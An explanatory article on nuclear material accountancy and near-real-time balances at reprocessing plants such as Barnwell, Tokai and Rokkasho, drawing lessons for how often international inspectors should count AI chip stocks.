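# Near-real-time accountancy and how often AI chip balances should be closed

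## What does it mean to close a material balance?

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for plutonium and uranium. A plant operator records what comes in and goes out, calculates from those records how much should be inside, and from time to time stops to measure how much is there. Inspectors then check the operator's figures. The international inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their job is to notice if a state takes civil material for weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines most of the field's terms.

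Traditionally, plant operators made this comparison about once a year. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator compares books and stock every few days or weeks while the plant keeps running. Engineers were developing it around 1980 for reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. An international agreement on AI chips would also need books on who holds how many chips, so anyone drafting one now has to choose how often to compare those books with the actual stock. The arithmetic is simple and is the same in both cases.

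### Book stock, physical stock and MUF

Accountants first draw a boundary, around a plant or part of one, across which they can measure everything that passes. They take the stock inside at one moment, add receipts and subtract shipments up to a later moment, and get the book stock, which is what ought to be there. Then they measure what they actually find, the physical stock. Book stock minus physical stock is the material unaccounted for (MUF), also called the inventory difference. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* writes it as

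MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X the increases, Y the decreases and PE the physical stock at the end.

Closing a balance means taking the inventory at a stated moment, the cut-off time, and computing this difference. Every record must use the same cut-off. If the shipping office books a drum as gone at noon and the stocktakers still count it at one o'clock, the balance shows a false gain. The closing stock becomes the opening stock of the next balance, and the time between successive closings is the balance interval.

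A hypothetical small plant starts the year with 20.0 kg of plutonium. It receives 50 batches of 4 kg each, 200.0 kg in all, and ships 195.0 kg. The book stock at year's end is 20.0 + 200.0 − 195.0 = 25.0 kg. The operator measures the contents and finds 24.4 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 25.0 − 24.4 = 0.6 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

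Has somebody taken 600 grams? Nobody can tell from that number alone.

### Why MUF is rarely zero

According to the IAEA glossary, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero where nuclear material sits in discrete objects that stay intact, such as fuel assemblies in a store, and any other value is a problem to investigate. Reprocessing plants handle solutions and powders, which operators can only measure, with some error each time. The glossary therefore says to expect a non-zero MUF at these plants even when nothing is missing.

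Britain publishes its inventory differences every year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) report *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* lists +1.121 kg of plutonium at Sellafield and +0.100 kg at Dounreay. Here a plus sign means an apparent gain, the reverse of the MUF convention. ONR's *Nuclear materials balance* explains that an apparent gain does not mean new plutonium has appeared, and that an apparent loss does not imply a real one.

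Measurement error is the everyday cause, but differences can also arise when powder sticks to equipment and settles in cracks, where a stocktaker cannot easily reach it. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes this happening at a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan, where the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. The operator had an instrument for measuring the stuck powder in place, but its uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg. That is more than one significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for losses in manufacture. So even if all the missing plutonium was dust in the gloveboxes, the measurements were too uncertain to rule out the theft of enough for a bomb. The operator eventually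 spent $100 million on removing and cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and in November 1996 announced a MUF below 10 kg.

Measurement errors can be random or systematic, and the difference matters a good deal for how often to close a balance. Random errors are sometimes high and sometimes low, so they partly cancel. Systematic errors persist and add up, as when a badly calibrated scale reads slightly high every time.

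Suppose each 4 kg receipt in the small plant carries a random error of typically 1%, or 40 g, and a systematic error of typically 0.5%, or 20 g. Over the year's 50 batches, the random errors grow only with the square root of the number of batches, to 40 × √50, or about 280 g. The systematic error grows in proportion to the number of batches, to 20 × 50 = 1,000 g, which is more than three times the random error. More measurements on the same scale won't reduce the systematic error, so the operator has to recalibrate the scale.

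Stocks behave a little differently from flows. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a program that simulates such balances, works through the algebra. If the same instrument measures both the opening stock C₀ and the closing stock C₁, with relative random error δR and relative systematic error δS, the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the change in stock is

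C₁²(δR² + δS²) + C₀²(δR² + δS²) − 2C₀C₁δS²

The last term is there because a scale that reads high inflates both stocks, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the excess. If the two stocks are equal, the systematic error cancels. With the same 1% and 0.5% errors, the small plant's stocks of 20.0 and 24.4 kg contribute about 0.3 kg of uncertainty, nearly all of it random.

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that all these errors together would give the MUF if nothing were missing. The squares of independent errors add. Receipts contribute 1.04 kg (the 280 g and the 1,000 g combined in this way), stocks 0.3 kg and shipments, say, 0.5 kg, so sigma-MUF is √(1.04² + 0.3² + 0.5²), or about 1.2 kg. A MUF of 0.6 kg is therefore half a standard deviation, which a plant with nothing missing would routinely produce.

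### The test and the 3.3-sigma rule

Inspectors choose a threshold in advance and treat any MUF above it as a sign of loss. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) sets the threshold from the false-alarm probability, the chance of signalling a loss when there is none. If errors follow a normal distribution and the false-alarm probability is 5%, the threshold is 1.645 times sigma-MUF, or 2.0 kg for the small plant.

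Now let somebody remove an amount M. The bell curve keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to M. The detection probability is the share of the shifted curve that lies above the threshold:

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

Here σ is sigma-MUF and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Loss, in multiples of sigma-MUF | Detection probability | Loss in the small plant |
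|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 kg |
| 1 | 26% | 1.2 kg |
| 1.645 | 50% | 2.0 kg |
| 2.5 | 80% | 3.0 kg |
| 3 | 91% | 3.6 kg |
| 3.29 | 95% | 3.9 kg |

A loss equal to the threshold goes undetected half the time, because measurement error is as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of detection, M/σ − 1.645 must equal 1.645, so the loss must be 3.29 sigma-MUF, a requirement known as the 3.3-sigma rule.

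*Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems* (Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, 1980), a paper from Los Alamos, gives an example of the test missing a loss. The paper describes a simulation of ten successive balances in which 25 g was removed in every interval, or 250 g altogether. The total of the ten MUFs had a standard deviation of 100 g, which put the threshold at 165 g. The MUFs summed to 152 g, so the test did not signal a loss. It had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size.

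How many false alarms to accept depends partly on the consequences of an alarm, which Smith and colleagues say could include shutting down the plant. The IAEA glossary gives 1% as a typical false alarm rate, which raises the threshold to 2.33 sigma and the loss needed for 95% detection to almost 4 sigma. Lyman argued for accepting more false alarms. He reasoned that people put up with more of them at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and ought to do the same for plutonium.

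Accepting more false alarms hardly helps at a large plant, though. Lyman cites an estimate that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990 for the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. With a measurement uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of being detected. Dividing by 3.29 gives a sigma-MUF of about 75 kg. Accepting false alarms one year in five would lower the 246 kg only to about 186 kg. At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the loss of a single significant quantity would trigger the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing. The IAEA glossary still gives 1% as the expected measurement uncertainty for closing a balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant.

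Any such test assumes that the operator's records are honest. A diverter who leaves the records alone, so that the loss appears in the MUF, relies on sigma-MUF being large enough to hide it. One who falsifies the closing inventory can make the MUF come out at zero, and then inspectors have to measure the containers themselves. An alarm also proves very little until someone has investigated it. The British figures for 2024/25 show an apparent loss of 5.605 tonnes at Urenco's uranium site at Capenhurst, and ONR reports that the loss noted there exceeded the measurement accuracy expected of such a plant. The investigation accounted for all the material and traced the discrepancy to operational processes.

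### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A diverter who wants 8 kg can take it all within one or a few balance intervals, which is called abrupt diversion, or in small amounts over many intervals, which is called protracted diversion. In protracted diversion, each amount is small enough to be hidden by the measurement error of a single balance. Smith and colleagues regard protracted diversion as usually harder to detect, and their 25 g simulation shows why. Steady removals also look much like a systematic error, since both shift the MUF in the same direction every time.

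Whether a theft counts as abrupt or protracted diversion depends on the balance interval. Someone who removes 150 g of plutonium a week for a year takes 7.8 kg in total. This is protracted diversion if balances are closed weekly, because it appears as 52 small losses, but a yearly balance would show it as a single abrupt loss of 7.8 kg.

### The yearly inventory

The traditional way to close a balance at a reprocessing plant is to stop the plant. Smith and colleagues describe the practice in 1980, when operators shut down, cleaned out the process and drew one balance around the whole plant or a major part of it. Emptying the pipes and vessels leaves little material where it can't be measured. But the plant produces nothing while it is shut for inventory, which limits how often operators will do this in practice.

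An annual balance is slow to reveal a theft because, as Avenhaus and colleagues point out, a decision between "loss" and "no loss" is possible only at the end of the period. If somebody removes plutonium the day after a closing, inspectors cannot detect the loss from the balance for almost a year. The delay would average six months if thefts happened on random dates, but thieves can choose when to act. Seals, cameras and interim inspections cover part of the gap. Even so, a year is far longer than the conversion time, the time needed to turn separated plutonium into weapon components, which inspectors estimate in weeks.

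A chip balance uses the same equation with different entries: opening stock, plus production and imports, minus exports and retirements, compared with the stock that inspectors find. A country that began the year with 500,000 AI chips, made none, imported 200,000, exported 20,000 and retired 30,000 should hold 650,000. If inspectors count 646,000, then 4,000 are unaccounted for. Proposals for AI agreements already include many of the measures needed for such a balance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists chain-of-custody records along the supply chain and inspections of chip factories that include inventory audits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require parties to locate and inventory their larger chip clusters within 120 days and give at least 14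 days' notice of transfers. It would also count broken or surplus chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. Chips are countable objects, so in principle their MUF should be zero, as in a fuel store, although real counts will have errors. But chips emit no radiation for border detectors to pick up, a difference that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses, so verification depends more on the count. As with nuclear material, a loss can go unnoticed until the next balance. Chips that vanish the day after a yearly count could run elsewhere for most of a year before the next count shows they are missing. A shorter interval would reduce that time but require more counting.

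## How is a balance closed while a plant keeps running, and what did the trials find?

In near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), the operator closes a balance while plutonium solution is still moving through the plant. The operator declares a cut-off time, measures what is in the tanks, estimates what is everywhere else, computes the material unaccounted for (MUF) and adds it to the series of earlier MUF figures. *Near Real Time Material Accountancy* (Sellinschegg, Ikawa and colleagues, 1983) divides the work into measuring the stock at frequent intervals and testing the series statistically. Most of the problems in the trials came from the measuring.

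The method is feasible because most of the plutonium in a running plant is in tanks. In December 1980 specialists from Japan, the United States and West Germany began a workshop to find out how well NRTA could work at a large plant. To have common figures, they used the layout of a reference plant that would process 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year and extract 10 tonnes of plutonium, or 50 kg per working day. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, Karlsruhe, 1983) gives the amounts of plutonium inside the reference plant during normal operation.

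| Where the plutonium is | Amount | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 process tanks | 525 kg | Measurement |
| Pulse columns | 12 kg | Assumption or calculation |
| Evaporator | 12 kg | Assumption or calculation |
| Other process equipment | 6 kg | Assumption or calculation |
| Total | 555 kg | |

About 95% of the plutonium is where the operator can measure it by routine methods. The remaining 30 kg is nearly four significant quantities.

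### From cut-off time to MUF

The operator first declares a cut-off time, say six o'clock on Tuesday morning. A batch in a pipe at that moment has left one tank and not yet reached the next, so it is easy to miss or count twice. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a history of inspections at reprocessing plants, describes how inspectors and operators dealt with this at Tokai in Japan. They needed rules for choosing a time when as much plutonium as possible would be in calibrated tanks and as little as possible in places that nobody could measure. A country counting AI chips would need similar rules for chips that are on a ship or a repair bench at the cut-off.

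Next, the operator stirs the solution in each tank so that a sample will represent the whole tank, measures the volume, and sends a sample to a laboratory, which prepares it and measures the plutonium concentration. Volume times concentration gives the amount of plutonium, so 1,000 litres at 20 grams per litre contain 20 kg.

To find the volume of liquid in a tank, operators blow air through thin dip tubes that end at different depths. The pressure needed to push out a bubble depends on the depth and density of the liquid above the end of the tube. Operators convert depth into volume with a calibration curve, which they make by filling the tank in known steps.

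The goal at the Karlsruhe workshop was to finish all this in less time than the solution spends in a tank, roughly 8 to 24 hours. Inspectors could then, in principle, check a result while the same solution was still in the tank. The process flow, not the laboratory, would limit how often a balance could be closed.

A sample can be misleading even when the laboratory makes no mistake. Ehinger and Johnson report that at a small German reprocessing plant, also at Karlsruhe, the operator filtered samples before analysing them. The filter removed particles of undissolved fuel, so any plutonium in them went unmeasured. The particles ended up in the waste and contributed to the MUF.

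The plutonium in the columns and pipes is harder to measure. A pulse column is a tall vessel in which an organic solvent and an acid solution flow past each other, while pulses of pressure keep them mixed so that plutonium can pass from one to the other. The concentration changes along the column, so no single sample represents the contents. The simplest solution is to assume that the amount of plutonium never changes. The same amount is then in both the opening and the closing stock, so it cancels and the operator does not need to know its size. If the amount does change, however, the difference appears in the MUF. The workshop considered fluctuations of 10% either way around the 30 kg. A swing from the bottom of that range to the top would appear as 6 kg, three-quarters of a significant quantity, even though no plutonium had been lost or gained.

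The alternative is to calculate the contents from what flows in and out. The workshop tried three formulas. One assumes that the concentration varies exponentially along the column. Another divides the column into ideal stages and adds up the plutonium in each. The third starts with the known contents at steady running and adjusts them in proportion to small changes in the measured concentrations. All three leave out much of the chemistry and work best when the plant is running steadily.

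*Near-real-time verification approaches for the process area of reprocessing plants*, a Los Alamos paper, gives calculations in which the error from the extraction equipment may be insignificant in the whole balance compared with the errors from tanks and transfers. That is plausible for a plant like the Karlsruhe one, provided the contents of the columns stay as steady as the workshop assumed.

The operator can now compute the MUF. Suppose the reference plant's tanks hold 525.0 kg on Monday at six, and the operator assumes another 30.0 kg is elsewhere in the plant. Over the next 24 hours, 50.0 kg enters and 49.9 kg leaves as product and waste. The book stock on Tuesday is 555.0 + 50.0 − 49.9 = 555.1 kg. The operator measures 523.6 kg in the tanks and adds the same 30.0 kg, which makes 553.6 kg. The MUF is the difference between the two totals, 1.5 kg.

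The workshop assumed errors of 1% for the tanks and the input and 0.3% for the product, with random and systematic errors of equal size. If the plutonium is spread evenly over 25 tanks, each holds 21 kg with a random error of 0.21 kg, and these errors combine to 0.21 × √25, or about 1.05 kg, at each stocktaking. The tanks' systematic errors nearly cancel because the two stocks are almost equal. Two stocktakings and one day's transfers give a sigma-MUF of about 1.7 kg, so a MUF of 1.5 kg is unremarkable. The alarm threshold at a 5% false-alarm probability would be about 2.7 kg, and a 6 kg swing in the unmeasured stock would be well above that.

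Finally, the operator adds the 1.5 kg to the series. Successive figures are linked, because Tuesday's closing stock is also Wednesday's opening stock. If the operator measures that stock 1 kg too low, Tuesday's MUF will be 1 kg too high and Wednesday's 1 kg too low. Any test of the series has to allow for this.

For these balances, unlike the yearly inventory, the operator does not clean out the equipment, so the MUF includes whatever has stuck to it, as Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues point out in *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*. If deposits build up steadily, the MUF series looks much as it would if somebody were steadily removing plutonium. Frequent closings therefore did not replace the full inventory, which the operator at Tokai still took within 14 months of the last one.

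### Barnwell: hourly balances with uranium

Engineers tried the method at Barnwell, South Carolina, where Allied-General Nuclear Services had built a large commercial reprocessing plant. A presidential directive suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977, and until the plant closed in 1983, the company used it for safeguards experiments. At first the engineers tested the entire process. By 1980 they had less money, so they pumped uranium solution in a closed loop through the section meant for purifying plutonium. They called each week-long test a minirun.

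*Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) describes the five miniruns of 1980. Each began with 400 to 500 kg of natural uranium. Once the process had settled, 70 to 75 kg of it was in the columns, pipes and evaporator. This was about a sixth of the total, compared with a twentieth in the Karlsruhe reference plant, so Barnwell was a severe test of the estimates for unmeasured stock. Every hour, a computer received flow rates, tank levels and densities, and closed balances for several overlapping parts of the loop. Most of the instruments were for process control, and nobody had improved them for accounting.

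The engineers also removed uranium on purpose. In the third minirun everyone knew when the removals would happen, but in the fourth nobody told the accounting staff.

In one series of tests, testers took progressively smaller amounts from a storage tank. Removals of 5.2 and 2.6 kg set off alarms, and the accountants estimated them at 6.0 and 3.1 kg. Removals of 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kg set off none. In the fifth minirun, somebody drew uranium from a tank over about a day. The accountants put the loss at 24 kg, and the company's records later showed 21 kg.

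During the unannounced tests, the running total of MUFs for the columns rose three times within 100 hours, and each rise set off alarms. Test removals caused two of the rises, and uranium escaping into an unmeasured waste stream caused the other. In that case the alarm correctly indicated that uranium had left the accounting area, but it could not distinguish a diversion from a process fault. At another point, a false reading of the product concentration distorted three balances in a row. In the fifth minirun a flowmeter had problems, and the team could continue only because they could also measure the same flow from a tank level.

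Dayem, Hakkila and colleagues (1982), in *Materials Loss-Detection Sensitivities Using Process-Grade Measurements at AGNS BNFP*, calculated the one-day loss that would have a 50% chance of detection with a false-alarm probability of 2.5%. That probability sets the threshold at 1.96 sigma, so the loss would need to be about 1.8 times as large to have a 95% chance of detection. The last column below gives this larger loss.

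| Part of the loop | Uranium inside | Uranium passing through per day | Loss for 50% detection | Loss for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small storage tank | Static stock | None | 4 kg | 7 kg |
| Columns | 40–45 kg | 144 kg | 12 kg | 22 kg |
| Columns, evaporator and sample tank | 95–100 kg | 144 kg | 18 kg | 33 kg |

For the columns, a loss of 8% of a day's flow has a 50% chance of being detected. Dayem and colleagues acknowledged that these one-day figures generally fell short of international goals, but they valued the miniruns for showing that ordinary process instruments could support balances this frequent.

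Part of the weakness came from the need for speed. The laboratory used a quick version of a standard uranium analysis, which took about ten minutes per sample and was accurate to around 5%, while the full version could be accurate to better than 0.1%. The level instruments had a stated accuracy of 5 to 10%, which an automatic calibration system improved to 0.2%.

The contents of the columns were persistently hard to estimate. At the end of four miniruns, the engineers drained the columns into tanks and measured what came out. Their formula had underestimated the totals by 1 to 35%. Earlier design studies had concluded that an accuracy of 10% would be enough.

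*Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) later reanalysed a minirun from May 1981, closing 19 balances around the columns, one every five hours. Beedgen assumed random and systematic errors of 20% each for the uranium in the columns, the lowest value in the operator's range of 20 to 76%. With those errors, a single balance under steady running had a standard deviation of about 8 kg, though only 30 kg of uranium passed through in five hours. About 70% of the variance came from the uranium in the columns. Beedgen applied four statistical tests to the series, and only one raised an alarm, at the eighth balance. It raised none after he averaged the hourly column readings and corrected errors in the figures for one column.

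The Barnwell engineers could close a balance every hour without stopping the process and detect removals of a few kilograms from a quiet tank. But they were working with clean uranium, in one section of a plant, for a week at a time. Running a plant with spent fuel for years is different, and the evidence on that comes from Japan.

### Tokai: from feasibility study to monthly routine

Japan's first reprocessing plant, at Tokai, started up in 1977 and processed 1,140 tonnes of spent fuel over the next thirty years. The United States convened the Tokai Advanced Safeguards Technology Experiment (TASTEX) there to help the IAEA develop techniques for a plant that ran continuously. Work on near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) began in 1978. In *An integrated Near-Real-Time Materials Accountancy Safeguards system*, Sawahata, Ikawa and colleagues (1981) reported that the proposed scheme would meet the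 IAEA's goals for both the amount detected and the speed of detection. The team then moved on to field tests and to procedures for the IAEA to verify the operator's figures.

A full-scale field test ran from September to December 1985. *An NRTA data processing system*, a report from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, describes the computer system that analysed the results. The system's developers judged that it could supply enough information under real plant conditions, and improved it after the test. In routine use, the operator and inspectors closed one balance a month.

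Published sources differ by a decade on when routine use began. Ehinger and Johnson give 1991 for Tokai. An IAEA article, *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, says the method has been in use at reprocessing plants since late 1990. Richet's *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (2014), which covers the IAEA's work at the Tokai site, gives 2000.

A change of software probably explains the gap. According to Richet, Norman and colleagues, in *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool*, the IAEA decided in 1997 to replace its evaluation program. Only the new program could run the calculations specific to the Tokai reprocessing plant, which account for how errors in calibrating one tank affect many measurements. So the monthly balances most likely began around the end of 1990, and the later date is when the new program arrived.

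Ehinger and Johnson report that one major problem in routine use was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors, on which sigma-MUF depends. If the operator declares errors half as large as the true ones, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms will give about 21%. If it declares errors twice as large as the true ones, the threshold doubles, and so does the loss needed for a 50% chance of detection. An operator planning a diversion would therefore have a reason to overstate its errors. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that operators must establish the random and systematic errors of every relevant measurement and update these estimates periodically.

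Another problem was the unmeasured stock in pipes, pumps, sampling pots, separators and evaporators. The amount varied with how the plant was running, so the operator had to establish it for different operating conditions.

Each month the operator also had to collect data from the whole process for the same cut-off time while material was still flowing, and the inspectors had to verify the data within a limited window. The plant was only partly digital, and no instrument fed data directly to the accounting office. The IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts while the plant was operating and brought in more for the monthly check. Its software was awkward for inspectors to use, and the results regularly needed interpretation and follow-up.

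The plant stopped reprocessing in 2007, but accounting became difficult again when the operator began to flush out the remaining material in 2022. In *The Effort for the nuclear material recovery from the reprocessing process*, Kato, Shimizu and colleagues (2023) attribute the difficulty to uneven concentrations in the equipment. During normal production, the solution flowed around the clock and was fairly uniform, so the amount in the process was relatively easy to estimate. During the flush-out, acid went through the equipment first, then solution from dissolved fuel, then rinsing liquid. Concentrations upstream and downstream now differed, so the old way of estimating the amount in the process could give the wrong answer. The operator added a sampling point and reported an interim MUF to the Japanese regulator and the IAEA every month.

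Fuel powder left around the cutting machine had never reached the tank where the operator first measured plutonium accurately. Dissolving and measuring it also reduced the accumulated difference between the plutonium the reactors had shipped and what the plant had received.

The IAEA also applied NRTA to plants on the same site that make fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. *Systems Work for PFPF Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Pillay, Picard and colleagues, 1990) describes early design work for one of them, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, where the MUF later reached about 69 kg. More frequent balances could have shown sooner that the MUF was building up, but would not have improved measurements of the dust in the gloveboxes.

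Richet and colleagues date the first use of NRTA at Japan's plutonium fuel plants to the mid-1990s. Richet lists 1999 for the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, which again fits the change of software. NRTA began at a smaller fuel plant in 2007 and at the plant that converts plutonium solution into powder in 2014. IAEA analysts look for early changes in the series to decide whether to follow up.

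### Rokkasho: a balance every ten days

Rokkasho, in northern Japan, was designed for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, about eight times the throughput of Tokai. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA discussed how to safeguard a plant of this size. They recommended techniques such as NRTA to detect losses in time, and said measurements would have to become more accurate.

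To achieve this, the operator built a scale model of the extraction columns to develop formulas for their contents, and another of the plutonium evaporator. The Japanese also built an exact copy of the tank in which the plant would make its first accurate measurement of dissolved fuel. Even so, a serious fault appeared only after the real tank was in place. Its dip tubes had sheaths to hold them steady during stirring, and air bubbles collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

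Calibration was also slow. The IAEA reviewed hundreds of vessels and decided that just under 100 mattered for safeguards. Inspectors watched three complete rounds of calibration for the most important of these.

The IAEA had intended to verify the stock once a month, but the automatic sampling system could take only a few samples at the same time, too few to verify the whole inventory at one cut-off. Inspectors instead verified the stock about every ten days, which needed fewer samples each time, and scheduled the cut-off for when most of the plutonium would be in vessels where it could be measured. Inspectors of AI chips could face a similar choice between one large count and several smaller samples if they have too few people to visit every site at once.

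Even with these methods, a plant could probably lose one bomb's worth of plutonium, 8 kg, without the accounting detecting it. *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* (Frey, Bakel and colleagues, 2011), written largely from US laboratories, found a low probability of detecting such a loss at plants such as Rokkasho, even with the most optimistic of the NRTA methods then in use. If Rokkasho's fuel contains the same share of plutonium as the Karlsruhe reference plant's, about 8 tonnes passes through in a full year, so a loss of 8 kg is one part in a thousand.

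The detection probability is particularly low at the front of the plant, where machines cut up the fuel and acid dissolves it. The reactor operator calculates how much plutonium arrives there, with an uncertainty of 5 to 10%. Frey and colleagues considered a scenario in which somebody deliberately leaves 8 kg of plutonium undissolved over 90 working days, so that it leaves the plant inside the fuel's discarded metal tubes. At the Karlsruhe ratio, and with 200 working days a year, about 3,600 kg of plutonium would enter the plant in those 90 days. The missing 8 kg would be 0.2% of that, far too little to notice with an uncertainty of 5%. Closing the balance more often would not make the reactor operator's calculations more accurate.

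Ehinger and Johnson reach the same conclusion about the plant as a whole. They write that experts had always known the available measurements could not statistically detect the loss of one significant quantity at a commercial plant. Ehinger contributed to both assessments, so they are not fully independent, but both fit Marvin Miller's 1990 estimate for a yearly balance at such a plant. Because of this limit, the IAEA added continuous tank monitoring, cameras and short-notice visits at Rokkasho.

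### THORP: an early discrepancy and a late response

In the trials, people were watching for losses, but a large real loss occurred during ordinary operation at Britain's Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), on the Sellafield site. On 20 April 2005 staff discovered that a pipe feeding an accountancy tank had broken. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, about 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing around 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities), had run onto the floor of a closed cell. The leak had started before 28 August 2004, so it had lasted at least almost eight months.

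The shipper/receiver difference compares the nuclear material that should be in the arriving fuel with the amount the plant measures after dissolving it. The difference grew because liquid leaked out before the tank, so the plant never measured it.

According to a US Department of Energy bulletin on the official Board of Inquiry's findings, the difference fell slightly outside its normal range in July and August 2004, but the safeguards staff were not worried by so small a deviation. A significant discrepancy followed in March 2005. The Board concluded that operators should have detected the leak much earlier. They had failed to respond properly to the discrepancies in the material balance, to uranium in samples from the cell's sump and to erratic readings from the sump's level gauge. The gauge had stuck, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the accounting calculation alerted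 the company instead, "albeit rather slowly".

The accounting helped to reveal the leak, but people caused much of the delay. Staff had a figure outside the normal range in the summer of 2004, and more frequent balances would have helped only if somebody had investigated the abnormal results.

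## Does closing the balance more often catch more, or less?

The operator at Tokai closed a balance every month, and inspectors at Rokkasho verified the stock about every ten days. Frequent closings catch more sudden losses than a single balance at the end of the year. But they can catch fewer losses when a diverter takes a little in every interval. Two statisticians proved this in 1974, several years before the trials at Barnwell and Tokai. Many of the tests proposed since then for near-real-time accountancy (NRTA) are designed to detect losses quickly without missing too many slow ones.

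### One yearly test against many

Avenhaus and Frick (1974) analysed accountancy as a game in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*. The diverter wants to take a total amount M over the year and divides it among the balance intervals to minimise the chance of detection. The inspector closes n balances, tests each one separately, and wins if any test signals a loss. The inspector may set a stricter threshold for some balances than for others, but the chance of at least one false alarm during the year must not exceed a fixed limit, such as 5%.

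The inspector never knows which pattern a diverter will use, so it makes sense to model the problem as a game and prepare for the pattern that is hardest to detect. Critics objected that nobody can put a value on what each player stands to gain or lose. Avenhaus (1982) replied in *Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* that under suitable assumptions the results do not depend on those values.

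Avenhaus and Frick proved that the best number of balances in this game is one, whatever the size of the loss and the limit on false alarms. They assumed that measurement errors are independent, and that the total error in measuring a year's transfers is the same however the inspector divides the year.

Their example shows how large the effect can be. The errors in a year's transfers had a standard deviation of about 8.0 kg, and each stocktaking had an error of about 0.1 kg, small enough to ignore here. The table below gives the results for a loss of 32 kg and a false-alarm budget of 5%. The diverter takes the same amount in every interval, which is the hardest pattern to detect when all the intervals are alike.

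| Closings per year | Loss per interval | Sigma-MUF per interval | Alarm threshold | Detection by one test | Detection over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0 kg | 8.0 kg | 13.1 kg | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 16.0 kg | 5.6 kg | 11.0 kg | 81% | 97% |
| 3 | 10.7 kg | 4.6 kg | 9.7 kg | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 8.0 kg | 4.0 kg | 8.9 kg | 41% | 88% |
| 12 | 2.7 kg | 2.3 kg | 6.0 kg | 7% | 59% |
| 52 | 0.6 kg | 1.1 kg | 3.4 kg | 0.6% | 25% |

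With monthly closings, the loss in each interval is a twelfth of the total. Because random errors partly cancel, sigma-MUF shrinks only by the square root of twelve, about 3.5, so the loss per interval drops from 4.0 times sigma-MUF to 1.2 times.

The threshold also has to rise. Each of the twelve tests can raise a false alarm, so keeping the total false alarm probability at 5% limits each test to about 0.4%, which raises the threshold from 1.645 sigma to 2.63 sigma. Twelve tests that each have a 7% chance of detecting a loss are together less likely to catch it than one test with a 99% chance. A chip inspectorate that tested every weekly count separately would also have to raise its thresholds to limit false alarms.

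At most plants the stocktaking error is too large to ignore, and it makes frequent closing less effective. A stocktaking is no more accurate after a day than after a year. If somebody spreads a theft evenly over a thousand intervals, each removal is tiny, but every balance still includes the full error of two stocktakings. Avenhaus and Frick proved that if every stocktaking has the same error and the transfer error divides equally among the intervals, the detection probability falls towards the false-alarm probability as the number of closings grows. If the false-alarm probability for the year is set at 5%, the probability of detecting a theft that year would also approach 5%.

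They proved that every extra closing lowers the detection probability when the intervals are equal and stocktaking is perfect. They could not prove this for every plant, but their numerical results suggested the same pattern.

### How long detection takes

The yearly balance does better in this game only because a detection in January counts the same as one in December. Avenhaus and Frick therefore also calculated the expected detection time, which is the average of the possible waits, weighted by their probabilities. In one version they counted a loss that no test detects as detected one interval after the end of the year, and in another they averaged only over the losses that the tests detected.

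Both versions gave the shortest time at an intermediate number of closings. With more closings, an alarm can come sooner, but each test is less likely to raise one. For the 32 kg loss in the table, the first version gives these averages, measured from the start of the year:

| Closings per year | Expected detection time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 months |
| 2 | 7.3 months |
| 3 | 6.7 months |
| 4 | 6.8 months |
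| 12 | 8.7 months |
| 52 | 10.6 months |

An inspector who closed the balance every week would wait on average almost four months longer for an alarm than one who closed it three times a year.

Avenhaus and Frick suggested setting the lowest acceptable detection probability, then closing as many balances as that minimum allows. In the example, a 90% minimum allows three closings, because a fourth would lower the detection probability to 88%. The resulting four-month interval is still much longer than plutonium's conversion time of a few weeks. So at this plant, separate tests cannot provide both a 90% chance of catching a patient diverter and a timely result.

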